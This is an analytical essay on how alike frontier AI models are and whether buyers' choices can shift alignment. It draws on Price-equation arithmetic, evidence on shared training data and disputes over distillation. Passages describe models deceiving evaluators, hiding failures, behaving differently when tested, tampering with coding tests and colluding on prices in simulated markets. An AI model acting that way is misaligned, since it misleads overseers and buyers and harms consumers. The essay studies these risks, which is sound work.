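# How similar frontier AI models are, and how far that limits market selection

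## Background: market selection and the argument from low variation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Several companies sell such models, and market selection is the shift in which models are used as buyers move between them. One hope is that market selection will favour models that behave well, and an opposite worry is that it will favour models that only appear to. Both assume that the models on sale differ in how they behave. If they hardly differ, buyers' choices will have little effect on the behaviour of the models in use.

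### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the development of a model as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. They then pretrain the model, which is a neural network, a large web of simple connected computing units. Whenever the model makes a mistake, training adjusts the strength of these connections (the "weights"). For a language model, a mistake is a bad guess at the next piece of text. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

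Post-training turns the base model into something people will pay for. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from checking whether the answer is correct. Post-training uses less computing power than pretraining but more human labour. It also strongly influences how the model handles requests it should refuse and whether it reports that it has failed at a task.

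Developers can take a shortcut called distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and it can work even when the teacher's weights are secret. By contrast, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which keeps the number of frontier developers small.

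Alignment is how far a model pursues what its users and developers intend, including when no one is checking. A model is badly aligned if it follows instructions when observed but fakes its test results at other times, even if it is pleasant to work with. Researchers can't measure alignment directly as a single number, so they measure alignment-relevant traits, such as how often a model deceives its user or takes an unauthorised action. Two models can score the same on one trait and very differently on another.

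### Who sells and who buys

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, described the business side of this market using usage data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Creators train the models. Inference providers run them on large computer clusters and charge by the token, a fragment of text. Some creators keep their models closed and control who may serve them, while others release the weights, so any company with the hardware can sell access. Between January and December 2025, the number of models on offer grew from about 250 to about 650, the number of creators from 43 to 85, and the number of inference providers from 27 to 90. Most of the new creators specialised in open models. The buyers in these data are firms and app developers. The *International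 AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the number of consumers separately, at almost a billion people.

Buyers do switch between models. In 2025 models from Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the top share on OpenRouter at some point, and none of the ten leading models at the end of the year had existed ten months earlier. So if market selection on alignment is weak, a lack of switching is probably not the main reason. But OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, which probably attracts customers who like to switch. Much of the movement also stays within one family of models. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet line took business mainly from older Sonnet models. In any given month more than half of firms relied on a single model, and most of the firms that used several still gave over 90% of their usage to one.

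### The hope and the worry

The forum essay *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* argues that companies that fail to give customers what they want tend to lose out to companies that do, so market forces, along with regulation, should shape the values of AI more than the private values of its developers do. The essay makes the large assumption that someone has solved the technical problem of alignment, so its claim is about which values buyers will get if developers can instil values reliably. The stronger hope is that buyers will also help make developers' methods for instilling values reliable.

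Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put forward a seller's version of that stronger hope. He argues in Time's *Inside Anthropic* that the way his company competes can set off a "race to the top" on safety. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told the journalist Jeremy Kahn. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, also quotes a manager at the software company Salesforce, whose customers in finance and health care pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure than competitors' models.

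This is decent evidence that some buyers care, but weaker evidence that their concern drives the market. In the same article, Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to better performance on the tasks they pay for, above all coding. The design company Figma chose Claude for the code it generated, and Microsoft added it to its office software because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Also, when a bank's IT department calls a model "secure", it means that outsiders cannot easily trick the model into leaking secrets or producing harmful text, which is a narrower property than being aligned.

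The opposite worry, that selection favors models that hide their failures, began as a worry about training. The essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* imagines a capable model, Alex, that understands how its developers train it. The people who judge Alex's outputs make systematic errors, so in many situations deceit earns more reward than honesty, and the best way for Alex to collect reward is to appear safe and aligned at all times. The same worry applies to markets, where buyers take the place of the judges and reward what they can see. A model that conceals its failures will look better in a trial than one that reports them. The trial may also be a poor guide to how the model behaves later, because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment.

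Judges and buyers select among different things. Reinforcement learning selects among the many varied outputs of a single model during training, whereas a market selects among finished products. So even if rival models were identical, the original worry about Alex would remain. Their similarity would matter only to the question of whether buyers make things worse.

### Ten vendors, one model

Suppose ten vendors sell the same model under different names without disclosing where it came from, and the model takes an unauthorised action in 2 of every 100 long tasks. A bank puts all ten products through months of trials and signs with the vendor whose product did best. The differences it saw were due to chance, so the model it gets still oversteps in 2 of every 100 tasks. More careful testing would only have taught the bank that the products were the same. Other customers run their own trials,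 and some vendors lose business or close, but the average across the market stays at 2 in 100.

When all ten products share a model, the market cannot select for hidden misconduct either. Suppose the model behaves perfectly in every trial and badly afterwards. Every buyer is misled, but no vendor gains on the others, because all ten products give the same false impression. The buyers' choices therefore do not change the share of the market's output that is hidden misconduct.

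Part of this market already exists. Demirer and colleagues report that some open models have more than 20 providers. These providers differ in price, speed and uptime, and compete hard on all three. Selection among providers of the same model can be strong without affecting its dispositions, because they all run the same weights.

The thought experiment leaves out three things that real buyers and sellers can do.

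- Buyers can refuse to buy at all. That changes how much AI is in use, though not which AI.
- Vendors can wrap the same model in different software. A filter that blocks harmful outputs, or a rule that the product must ask before it deletes a file, makes one product behave better than another even when the model inside is the same.
- A vendor that notices what the bank wants can pay for a better-behaved model.

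The last is the serious one. Demand shifts customers among existing models, and it also gives developers a reason to make new ones. The example of ten identical products shows that the shift among existing models can fail completely. It doesn't show whether one vendor would offer something different, or whether the other nine would copy it within a month.

In the discussion of *Want to win the AGI race?*, a forum essay, one commenter defends its author by arguing that governments, the press and the public, as well as consumer demand, would make it nearly impossible to release a very powerful unaligned model. Whether or not this is right, rules, unlike market selection, do not depend on variation between models. A rule that binds every seller works just as well when all their models are identical.

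### The argument in premises

The argument from low variation generalises from the ten vendors to the real market:

1. Market selection acts only on differences between the models on offer.
2. Developers build frontier models in much the same way, and the models behave much alike.
3. The models therefore differ little in alignment-relevant traits.
4. Competition keeps them alike.

Conclusion: market selection on alignment is weak in either direction, whether it would have favoured well-behaved models or models that only appear well behaved.

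Premise 1 is conceptual. It follows from the definition of selection, so no market survey could refute it, although how much change a given spread allows is a mathematical question. The other premises are empirical, and any of them could be false today or become false next year.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, and premise 2 is there mainly to support it. The conclusion would stand even if models were built very differently, as long as they deceived their users equally often. But if one model deceived its users five times as often as another, the argument would fail, even if the two were built almost identically. The "therefore" in premise 3 marks an inference from general similarity to similarity in one respect, and such inferences can be wrong, since even identical twins can differ in whether they pay their debts.

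Premise 4 extends the conclusion beyond the current models. The leading models turn over in less than a year, so this year's spread is a poor guide to next year's unless something holds the spread down. Premise 4 is also the hardest of the four to interpret, because low variation can itself be a result of buyers' influence. Suppose buyers punish some bad habit so reliably that every developer trains it out. The models are then alike in that respect, and anyone who measured only the remaining spread might wrongly conclude that buyers had no influence.

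### Four kinds of sameness

People who call AI models "all the same" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often a poor guide to another. All four go together for the ten vendors, but in the real market one can be true while another is false.

Models can share training data, network design, training methods and even outputs distilled from the same teacher. According to the component-sharing hypothesis, models with common components will tend to produce correlated outputs. Shared components are a reason to expect similar behaviour, but the similarity still has to be measured. Two developers can start from much the same material and end up with different behaviour, particularly because of post-training.

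*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. This is different from measuring how many mistakes each model makes. If model A fails on ten of 100 tasks, and model B fails on the same ten plus another ten, their errors overlap heavily, but A is plainly the better purchase, and a market of careful buyers would move towards it. If A and B instead each fail on ten tasks with no overlap, choosing between them gains a buyer nothing on average, but using one to check the other could catch every failure.

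So shared errors mostly affect what buyers can do with the models they have, but they also affect what buyers can find out about models. Companies often use one model to grade another, and Kim and colleagues found that the grading model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. A buyer who relies on such grades may underestimate the gap between two products.

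Models can also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer, such as for a story or a shop name. Kim and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resemble each other much more than different people's do. This similarity matters for culture and for anyone who hopes to get a second opinion from another model. It is only loosely connected with alignment, because ten models might all suggest the same shop name and still differ greatly in how often they lie about having finished a job.

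Finally, models can have equal levels of a trait, such as the same rate of deception or of unauthorised action. Only this kind of similarity, the kind claimed in premise 3, directly limits selection on the trait. Each trait needs its own measurement, because the models available to buyers could differ widely in deception but not at all in unauthorised action.

One experiment suggests that premise 3 needs scrutiny. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes simulated markets in which language models set prices for competing firms. The propensity to collude was a property of the model, and it differed widely among models of roughly equal capability. Some held prices high, while others followed just below. The model that anchored the market at a high price earned the least of the three collusive models. Its partners undercut it by a few cents, and once the market had settled, it responded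 to a new undercut only about one time in five.

Whether collusion counts as misalignment depends on whose intentions matter, because the firm that deploys the model may welcome the extra profit while its customers and the competition authorities do not. Either way, the tendency to collude harms people, and it varied among models that a capability test would have rated as similar. Market selection could therefore act on it, though perhaps in an unwelcome way. A firm seeking profit in such a market would have reason to avoid a model that leads the way in raising prices, and to buy one that profits after another model has raised them.

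## How much change selection can produce from a given spread

The premise that a market can act only on differences between the models on offer comes from evolutionary biology, where it has an exact mathematical form. We can use that form to calculate how weak selection is.

### Lewontin's conditions

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the standard statement of Darwin's argument about natural selection, reducing it to three principles: individuals in a population differ; different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates; and fitness is heritable, so the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too. As long as all three hold, the population will evolve.

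Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he counted cultural inheritance as well as genetic. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are still under selection if one divides faster. This matters for AI because total use is growing quickly, so a model can lose share to its rivals even while its own use doubles.

Selection can act on a difference only if it affects success. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues on RNA molecules copied by an enzyme. When the tube contained a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the difference between the strains no longer affected growth. Similarly, in a market where no buyer checks for deception, differences in how much models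 deceive would not affect which ones sell.

Economists had applied similar reasoning to firms before Lewontin wrote. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can still predict where the traffic will be. But the prediction would fail if every traveller had picked the same road without petrol. Alchian therefore insists that the economy selects from what firms have tried, and that the prize goes to the relatively fastest "even if all the competitors loaf". In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection.

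In *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) treat a firm's routines as its source of inheritance. Routines persist and are hard to copy perfectly because they rest largely on tacit knowledge. When results disappoint, the firm searches for new routines, much as mutation supplies new genes, and the market selects among them. An AI developer's post-training methods look at least partly like routines of this kind.

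In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions and that selection will favour selfish systems. He expects variation because users want different things, and because less responsible companies will tell their agents "don't get caught breaking the law" where others say "don't break the law". He counts any similarity between one version and the next as inheritance. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse the network designs, datasets and training environments that worked before.

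The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that these conditions are minimal, and that a process can meet them to a greater or lesser degree. They point out in *The Selfish Machine* that AI developers borrow from each other's lineages and replace whole designs at once, and that both habits weaken natural selection. Their point about degree holds even if Hendrycks is right about everything else, because showing that some variation exists doesn't show how much change it can produce. Hendrycks himself cites a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher under which the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation, so the speed of the process he fears depends on a spread he doesn't measure.

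### The selection term of the Price equation

Give each model three numbers. Its share of total use is q. Its trait is z, for example the percentage of long tasks in which it takes a harmful action. Its growth factor is w, this year's use divided by last year's. Every average below weights each model by its starting share, so the mean of w is the growth of the whole market. The change in the mean trait then follows in a few lines:

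1. A model's new share is its old share times its growth relative to the market: q × w / mean w.
2. The new mean of the trait adds up each model's trait times its new share. That comes to mean(w × z) / mean w.
3. Subtracting the old mean leaves (mean(w × z) − mean w × mean z) / mean w.
4. The part in brackets is, by definition, the covariance of w and z, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together.

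So, as long as no model changes its own behaviour in the meantime:

**change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w**

George Price (1970) published the equation in this form for gene frequencies and noted that it also works outside genetics. For example, if students' chances of finishing a course depend on their IQ, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enrol and those who complete it. Buyers' choices among AI models can change the mean harmful-action rate in the same way. If a model's growth is unrelated to its harmful-action rate, the covariance is zero and the mean stays the same, however much buyers switch.

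The full Price equation has another term, for changes in the trait between parent and offspring. In a market, this "transmission" term covers changes a developer makes by retraining or replacing a model. The example below sets it to zero at first.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, says that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing. He reports that critics find it trivial, and replies that beginners still need to learn it. The argument from low variation benefits from the equation being an identity, because it then holds in every market. But the equation covers only one round of selection at a time. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* notes, using the example of songs that people pass on, that the covariance may be different in the next generation. Similarly, buyers who shun deceptive models this year could favour them next year.

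### An upper limit

The size of a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. García-Pintos (2024), in *Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits*, uses this fact to derive speed limits for evolution. For a market the limit is:

**size of the change ≤ standard deviation of z × coefficient of variation of w**

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of growth divided by mean growth, so it measures how unevenly use of the models grows. The trait's standard deviation measures how much the models differ in that trait. If either is zero, selection changes nothing. García-Pintos notes that a population reaches the limit when growth is a straight-line function of the trait. In a market, that would mean buyers respond only to this trait. Real buyers also care about price, speed and coding skill, so a real market should fall well short of the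 limit.

Biologists call the square of this coefficient the "opportunity for selection". *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides*, a paper on controlling rats and other pests, explains that this measure is useful because it limits how much any trait can change, including traits that are hard or impossible to measure. The same limit applies to hidden misconduct. An analyst with only usage data could calculate the most that buyers' choices can have changed it in a year, in standard deviations of the misconduct. Converting that to percentage points would still require measuring how much the models differ in misconduct.

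### Four models in two markets

Suppose two markets each have four models, and each model starts with a quarter of all use in its market. The models behave almost alike in the narrow market but not in the wide one. In both markets, buyers then shift towards the better-behaved models in exactly the same way.

| | Share before | Share after | Harmful-action rate, narrow market | Harmful-action rate, wide market |
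|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| Model B | 25% | 30% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Model C | 25% | 20% | 10.5% | 12% |
| Model D | 25% | 10% | 11% | 22% |
| Mean before | | | 10% | 10% |
| Mean after | | | 9.65% | 6.5% |

If total use stays constant, the growth factors are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.45. In the narrow market, the trait's standard deviation is 0.79 points, so the mean could fall by at most 0.354 points, and it falls by 0.35. In the wide market, the standard deviation is 7.97 points, the limit is 3.56 and the mean falls by 3.5. Both falls are close to their limits because the example's buyers consider almost nothing except harmful actions.

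In the reverse case, the worst model gets 40% of use and the best gets 10%. This could happen if the worst model were also the best at hiding what it does. The mean then rises to 10.35% in the narrow market and to 13.5% in the wide one. A small spread therefore limits bad selection as much as it limits good selection. It also limits the effect of luck, since García-Pintos finds that a trait with little variability responds less to random changes in the population.

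The example assumes that a two-point gap between best and worst moves as many customers as a 21-point gap, which is generous to the narrow market. Buyers who follow a leaderboard might behave like this, since a ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps. Buyers who compare the rates would react less to smaller gaps. For this case, Gardner also gives another form of Price's equation, in which the selection term equals the slope of growth against the trait multiplied by the trait's *variance*, the square of the standard deviation. In the wide market, each extra point of harmful actions lowers a model's growth factor by about 0.055. With the same slope in the narrow market, the mean falls from 10% to about 9.97%. This effect is a hundredth of that in the wide market because the spread is a tenth as large.

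### Picking the best of several models

A single buyer wants a better model than a random pick would give, and their choice doesn't move the market. If the trait is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of two independent models is expected to beat the average by 0.56s, the best of five by 1.16s, and the best of ten by 1.54s.

Frontier models may not be independent. Part of each one's behaviour may come from causes they have in common, such as similar training text. Call the correlation due to these causes r. The common part makes all the models better or worse together, so no choice among them can exploit it. That leaves a fraction 1 − r of the variance for the buyer to work with, and the formula becomes:

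**expected gain = s × √(1 − r) × constant for n**

With five models, the gain is 1.16 standard deviations at r = 0 and 0.52 at r = 0.8. If s is 4 percentage points, a buyer who chooses carefully can reduce harmful actions by about 4.7 points when the models are independent, but only about 2.1 when they are correlated. Adding vendors doesn't help much. At r = 0.8, ten models still give a gain of only 0.69 standard deviations, and the buyer would need more than a hundred to reach 1.16.

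In the formula, s is the spread expected among models built independently of each other, and nobody has a sample of such models. Whatever the models on sale have in common adds nothing to the spread measured among them, so discounting that spread for correlation would count the correlation twice. The formula also assumes that the buyer can see the trait.

### Selection uses up variation

If the wide market runs for another round with the same growth factors, the shares become roughly 53, 30, 13 and 3%, and the mean falls from 6.5% to about 4.4%. That is a drop of 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 in the first round. The first round had reduced the share-weighted variance from 63.5 to about 42.9, mostly because model D, the outlier at 22%, no longer had a quarter of the market. Growth had also become more even, since most use was now in the fast-growing models. A third round takes the mean to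 about 3.2%, and no number of further rounds can take it below 1%, the rate of model A.

In the narrow market, the mean can't fall below 9%. It reaches about 9.3% after three rounds and is almost 9% after ten, when nearly everyone uses model A and further selection has almost no effect.

Lewontin describes a case of fast selection in *Oenothera*, the evening primrose, where pollen with one version of a gene outcompetes pollen with the other by 2.7 to 1. If nothing opposed it, this advantage would cut the losing version's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations. He concludes that biologists should rarely find such genes in the wild unless some other kind of selection preserves the losing version.

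### Inheritance

In the example so far, when a bank moves from model D to model A, the conduct of the models in use improves at once, without inheritance. Inheritance starts to matter when new models replace the old ones, which happens within about ten months at the top of this market. Because many customers stay with the same family of models, a developer can keep the customers it won through good conduct even if its next model behaves worse.

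Suppose that after the first round in the wide market all four developers release new models and keep their shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. If each new model behaves just like its predecessor, the mean stays at 6.5%. If each new model's rate is only half as far from the old average of 10% as its predecessor's was, the rates become 5.5, 7.5, 11 and 16%, and the mean rises to 8.25%. If new models bear no relation to old ones, the expected mean returns to 10%, and the buyers' choices have improved behaviour for only one release cycle. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* sets out the breeder's equation, which biologists use to describe this effect. Under that equation, only the heritable fraction of the change that selection makes within a generation passes to the next.

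Hendrycks is right that developers reuse a great deal from one model to the next, but for this kind of inheritance, the things that made one developer's model better behaved than its rivals have to carry over. If every developer trains on the same public text, reusing it makes next year's models resemble this year's without preserving any difference between developers. A distinctive post-training method could preserve a difference if the developer sticks to it. Only measurements can show how far misconduct rates persist across releases.

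### Do small differences add up?

One objection is that buyers could turn small differences between models into a large change over enough rounds of selection, just as evolution made eyes and wings out of small differences.

Selection among a fixed set of models can't take the narrow market's mean below the 9% floor, but new releases can renew the variation. Suppose that after every round, developers release new models that are centred on the level the market has reached and differ from each other as much as the old ones did. Some will be better than anything previously on sale. If buyers follow the rankings, the mean falls by 0.35 points every round and reaches 6.5% after ten rounds, a total fall equal to what the wide market achieved in one round.

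The objection is sound in principle, but its practical importance depends on some rather strong assumptions. If buyers respond to the size of the gaps between models and not to their ranking, each round yields about 0.034 points, and the same improvement takes about a hundred rounds. If new models keep only half of each gain, ten rounds bring the mean to 8.25%, and even that assumes that each new set of models starts where the last one ended. If ingredients shared by all developers pull every new model halfway back towards 10%, the gains stop accumulating. The mean then ends up alternating between about 9.65% after each set of releases and 9.3% after buyers have chosen. The objection also assumes that buyers want the same thing in every round.

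At ten months a round, ten rounds take more than eight years and a hundred take more than eighty. Hendrycks, however, argues that the number of generations matters more than the time they take, and that AIs that design their successors could go through generations in minutes. If so, even a tiny spread that keeps renewing itself could produce a lot of change. But buyers who need months to try out a product could not do the selecting at that speed, so this would be a different process from market selection.

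New releases can also introduce a large difference all at once. Boudry and Friederich stress that engineers can make big, deliberate leaps, which evolution mostly can't. If the maker of model D in the narrow market replaced it with a model that takes harmful actions in 2% of tasks, the lowest available rate would drop from 9% to 2%, and buyers could lower the average more in one round than they previously could in any number of rounds. If every developer halved its rate with its next release, the average would halve even if no customer switched models. García-Pintos's limit for populations with mutation allows for both effects. It uses the spread after mutation and has a separate term for any shift in the average that the mutations themselves cause.

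## What frontier developers have in common

The correlation r, which limits what a careful buyer can gain, depends partly on the ingredients that developers have in common. Outsiders know only some of these, because most developers stopped publishing the details around 2023.

### Text

The best public evidence about training text is old. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) compiles the sources that developers listed in the papers published with their models. Versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Google's PaLM and Microsoft's Phi were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM were also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books.

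Developers later stopped listing the sources of their training data. OpenAI named its sources for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4. Meta named them for the first Llama, but described the data for Llama 4 only as a mix of public text, licensed text and information from its own products. Vu and colleagues suspect that copyright lawsuits made companies cautious.

It is fairly safe to infer that developers' training data still overlaps. Developers usually keep some old data when they train a new model and add new text from the web, so a source they shared in 2022 is probably still in use. Outsiders can't estimate how much text each developer has that the others lack. Licensed archives may differ between companies, and rivals mostly can't access the information Meta collects through its own products.

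Developers that release their weights tend to say more about their methods, but what they disclose is weak evidence about closed models. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, yet Meta describes its data in one vague sentence. A closed developer that has paid for unusual data also has a good reason not to disclose it.

### Designs, recipes and suppliers

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) lists several other factors that could make models alike. Language models commonly use the transformer, a network design that relates each piece of a text to the others. They are all pretrained to predict the next token. Developers' fine-tuning procedures overlap, and training favours behaviour that scores well on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. The paper is a study of legal judgements, and it takes these factors from other work without testing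 them.

Training on the same task, predicting the next word, probably does more to make models similar than using the same network design. For a given body of text, there is only one best estimate of how likely each word is to come next. If two developers train on similar text and their models keep getting better at predicting it, the models will therefore end up making similar predictions, even if their networks differ.

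Developers also share a target in part of post-training, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards correct answers, and a mathematics problem has the same answer at every company. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that supervised fine-tuning beforehand makes this work better, since a model that can already solve more of the problems has better successes to learn from. But a model can pass a coding test either by writing good code or by tampering with the test, and which it learns may depend on how well its developer guards the tests. The same training method could therefore produce models that code equally well but differ in how honest they are about it.

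Training on human preferences can make models more alike, even though each company can choose its own raters and write its own instructions. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) asked models to review 742 books and compared the results with reader reviews on Goodreads, scoring sentiment from 0 to 1. The Goodreads averages for individual books ranged across the whole scale, while those for Meta's Llama-2-chat were mostly above 0.85. Wu and colleagues found similar narrowing in other models, including GPT-4, and their results suggest that alignment training is the likely cause. These models are old by now, but the suggested mechanism doesn't require companies to copy each other, because if raters everywhere like cheerful answers, each company will train its own models to be cheerful.

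Shared suppliers are the hardest common input to trace, because developers don't have to disclose them. If two developers hire the same firm to write example answers or build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, both models learn from the same people's habits. Some of the more specific public claims are about developers using another company's model as a supplier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments, and that Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, used it to write tasks, score training data and judge its models' outputs. When one model judges another's outputs during training, its preferences can spread to the other model even if that model never copies its sentences.

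### How distillation works

Distillation is the most direct way for one model's behaviour to get into another. An industry brief, Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), counts it as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive open licence. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student on the teacher's internal activity. A developer without that access has to work from the teacher's outputs, roughly as follows:

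1. The developer collects prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as finding bugs in code.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer throws away answers that are wrong or badly formatted.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
5. It may also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

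In the fourth step, the student learns to reproduce the whole answer, including its tone and mistakes, because the training doesn't separate features worth copying from accidental ones. The first step limits what the student can learn, so one that sees only coding answers learns little about how its teacher responds to a lonely teenager or someone planning a poisoning.

Distillation can also happen by accident. People post what models write, crawlers collect it, and the next generation of models trains on it. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI now writes up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. To study the consequences, they built a mathematical model with several developers. Each developer starts with public data that all of them use and private data of its own. After each release, the models' outputs go into a common pool, and every developer trains its next model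 on a mix of its old data and text from the pool.

Suppose five developers' models contribute equally to a pool of text that makes up 20% of each new training mix. Each developer then gets 4% of its mix from its own previous model and 16% from its rivals' models. Vu and colleagues found that training on rivals' text can help, because it may contain ideas missing from a developer's own data. One company's private data can therefore improve another company's model without being shared directly. The exchange can also make the models' performance on shared tasks more alike. Developers can filter out machine-written text, which would weaken both effects. The experiments measured performance, so we don't know from them whether dishonesty spreads as easily as knowledge.

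### Accusations and denials

Frontier developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Few people object to this, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. OpenAI has complained of it since early 2025. In a disclosure to a US House committee, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote code to access American models.

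In a February statement, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's reply. By September it was accusing seven developers.

| Developer accused | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
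| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count given |

The counts cover different lengths of time, so they can't be used to rank the developers by how much they depend on Claude. They also don't measure how much the exchanges changed the models trained on them. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

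On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI had found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts meant to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked a core group of them to Moonshot but, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, was unsure whether all the users were connected.

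Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). Alibaba, also accused, did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

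Outsiders can't check the account records behind the accusations, and the accusers have something to gain. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But some of the evidence comes from Chinese sources. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These sources describe researchers and companies using answers from American models to train Chinese ones, including Alibaba's Qwen. This comes close to an admission that the practice is widespread, though it doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

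The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove a particular case of distillation. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to make Kimi K3. China's foreign ministry answered that the country's AI progress was driven by "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). In its September report, Anthropic said Moonshot's campaign targeted its Opus models, so the report doesn't corroborate the claim about Fable. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers thought the evidence was lacking and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

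Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Kimi K3 introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A model could learn this from a deliberately collected dataset of Claude's answers or from the many that people have posted online. A high rate would fit the first explanation better but wouldn't prove it.

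Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If so, the market with one model under several names has existed, at least for some customers some of the time, and anyone who compared Kimi with Claude during those days may have received both answers from Claude.

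### The component-sharing hypothesis

Concern about shared ingredients predates the current models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many employers or lenders rely on the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to different algorithms that share parts. They proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that such systems will tend to fail the same people.

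The test divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent, so that the measure wouldn't simply reflect accuracy. For example, if two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, 1% would be wrongly refused by both if the errors were independent. If 3% are actually wrongly refused by both, the ratio is 3.

In their first experiments, they trained simple models on German credit records and US census data to predict different things, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. Sometimes all the models learned from the same people's records, and sometimes each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, though not in every comparison. Each model's error rate was almost the same either way, so accuracy scores would not have shown the difference.

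The gap between shared and separate samples also closed as the samples grew, since two very large samples of one population are nearly interchangeable. If this carries over from census tables to web text, models could learn much the same thing from two huge but separate crawls of the web, and a developer would need a different kind of text to produce a different model.

The results for shared models were less clear. Bommasani and colleagues compared image classifiers they built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, with classifiers they trained from scratch on photographs of celebrities. Contrary to their expectation, the classifiers trained from scratch failed together more often, perhaps because they were trained on only one set of photographs and all learned its quirks.

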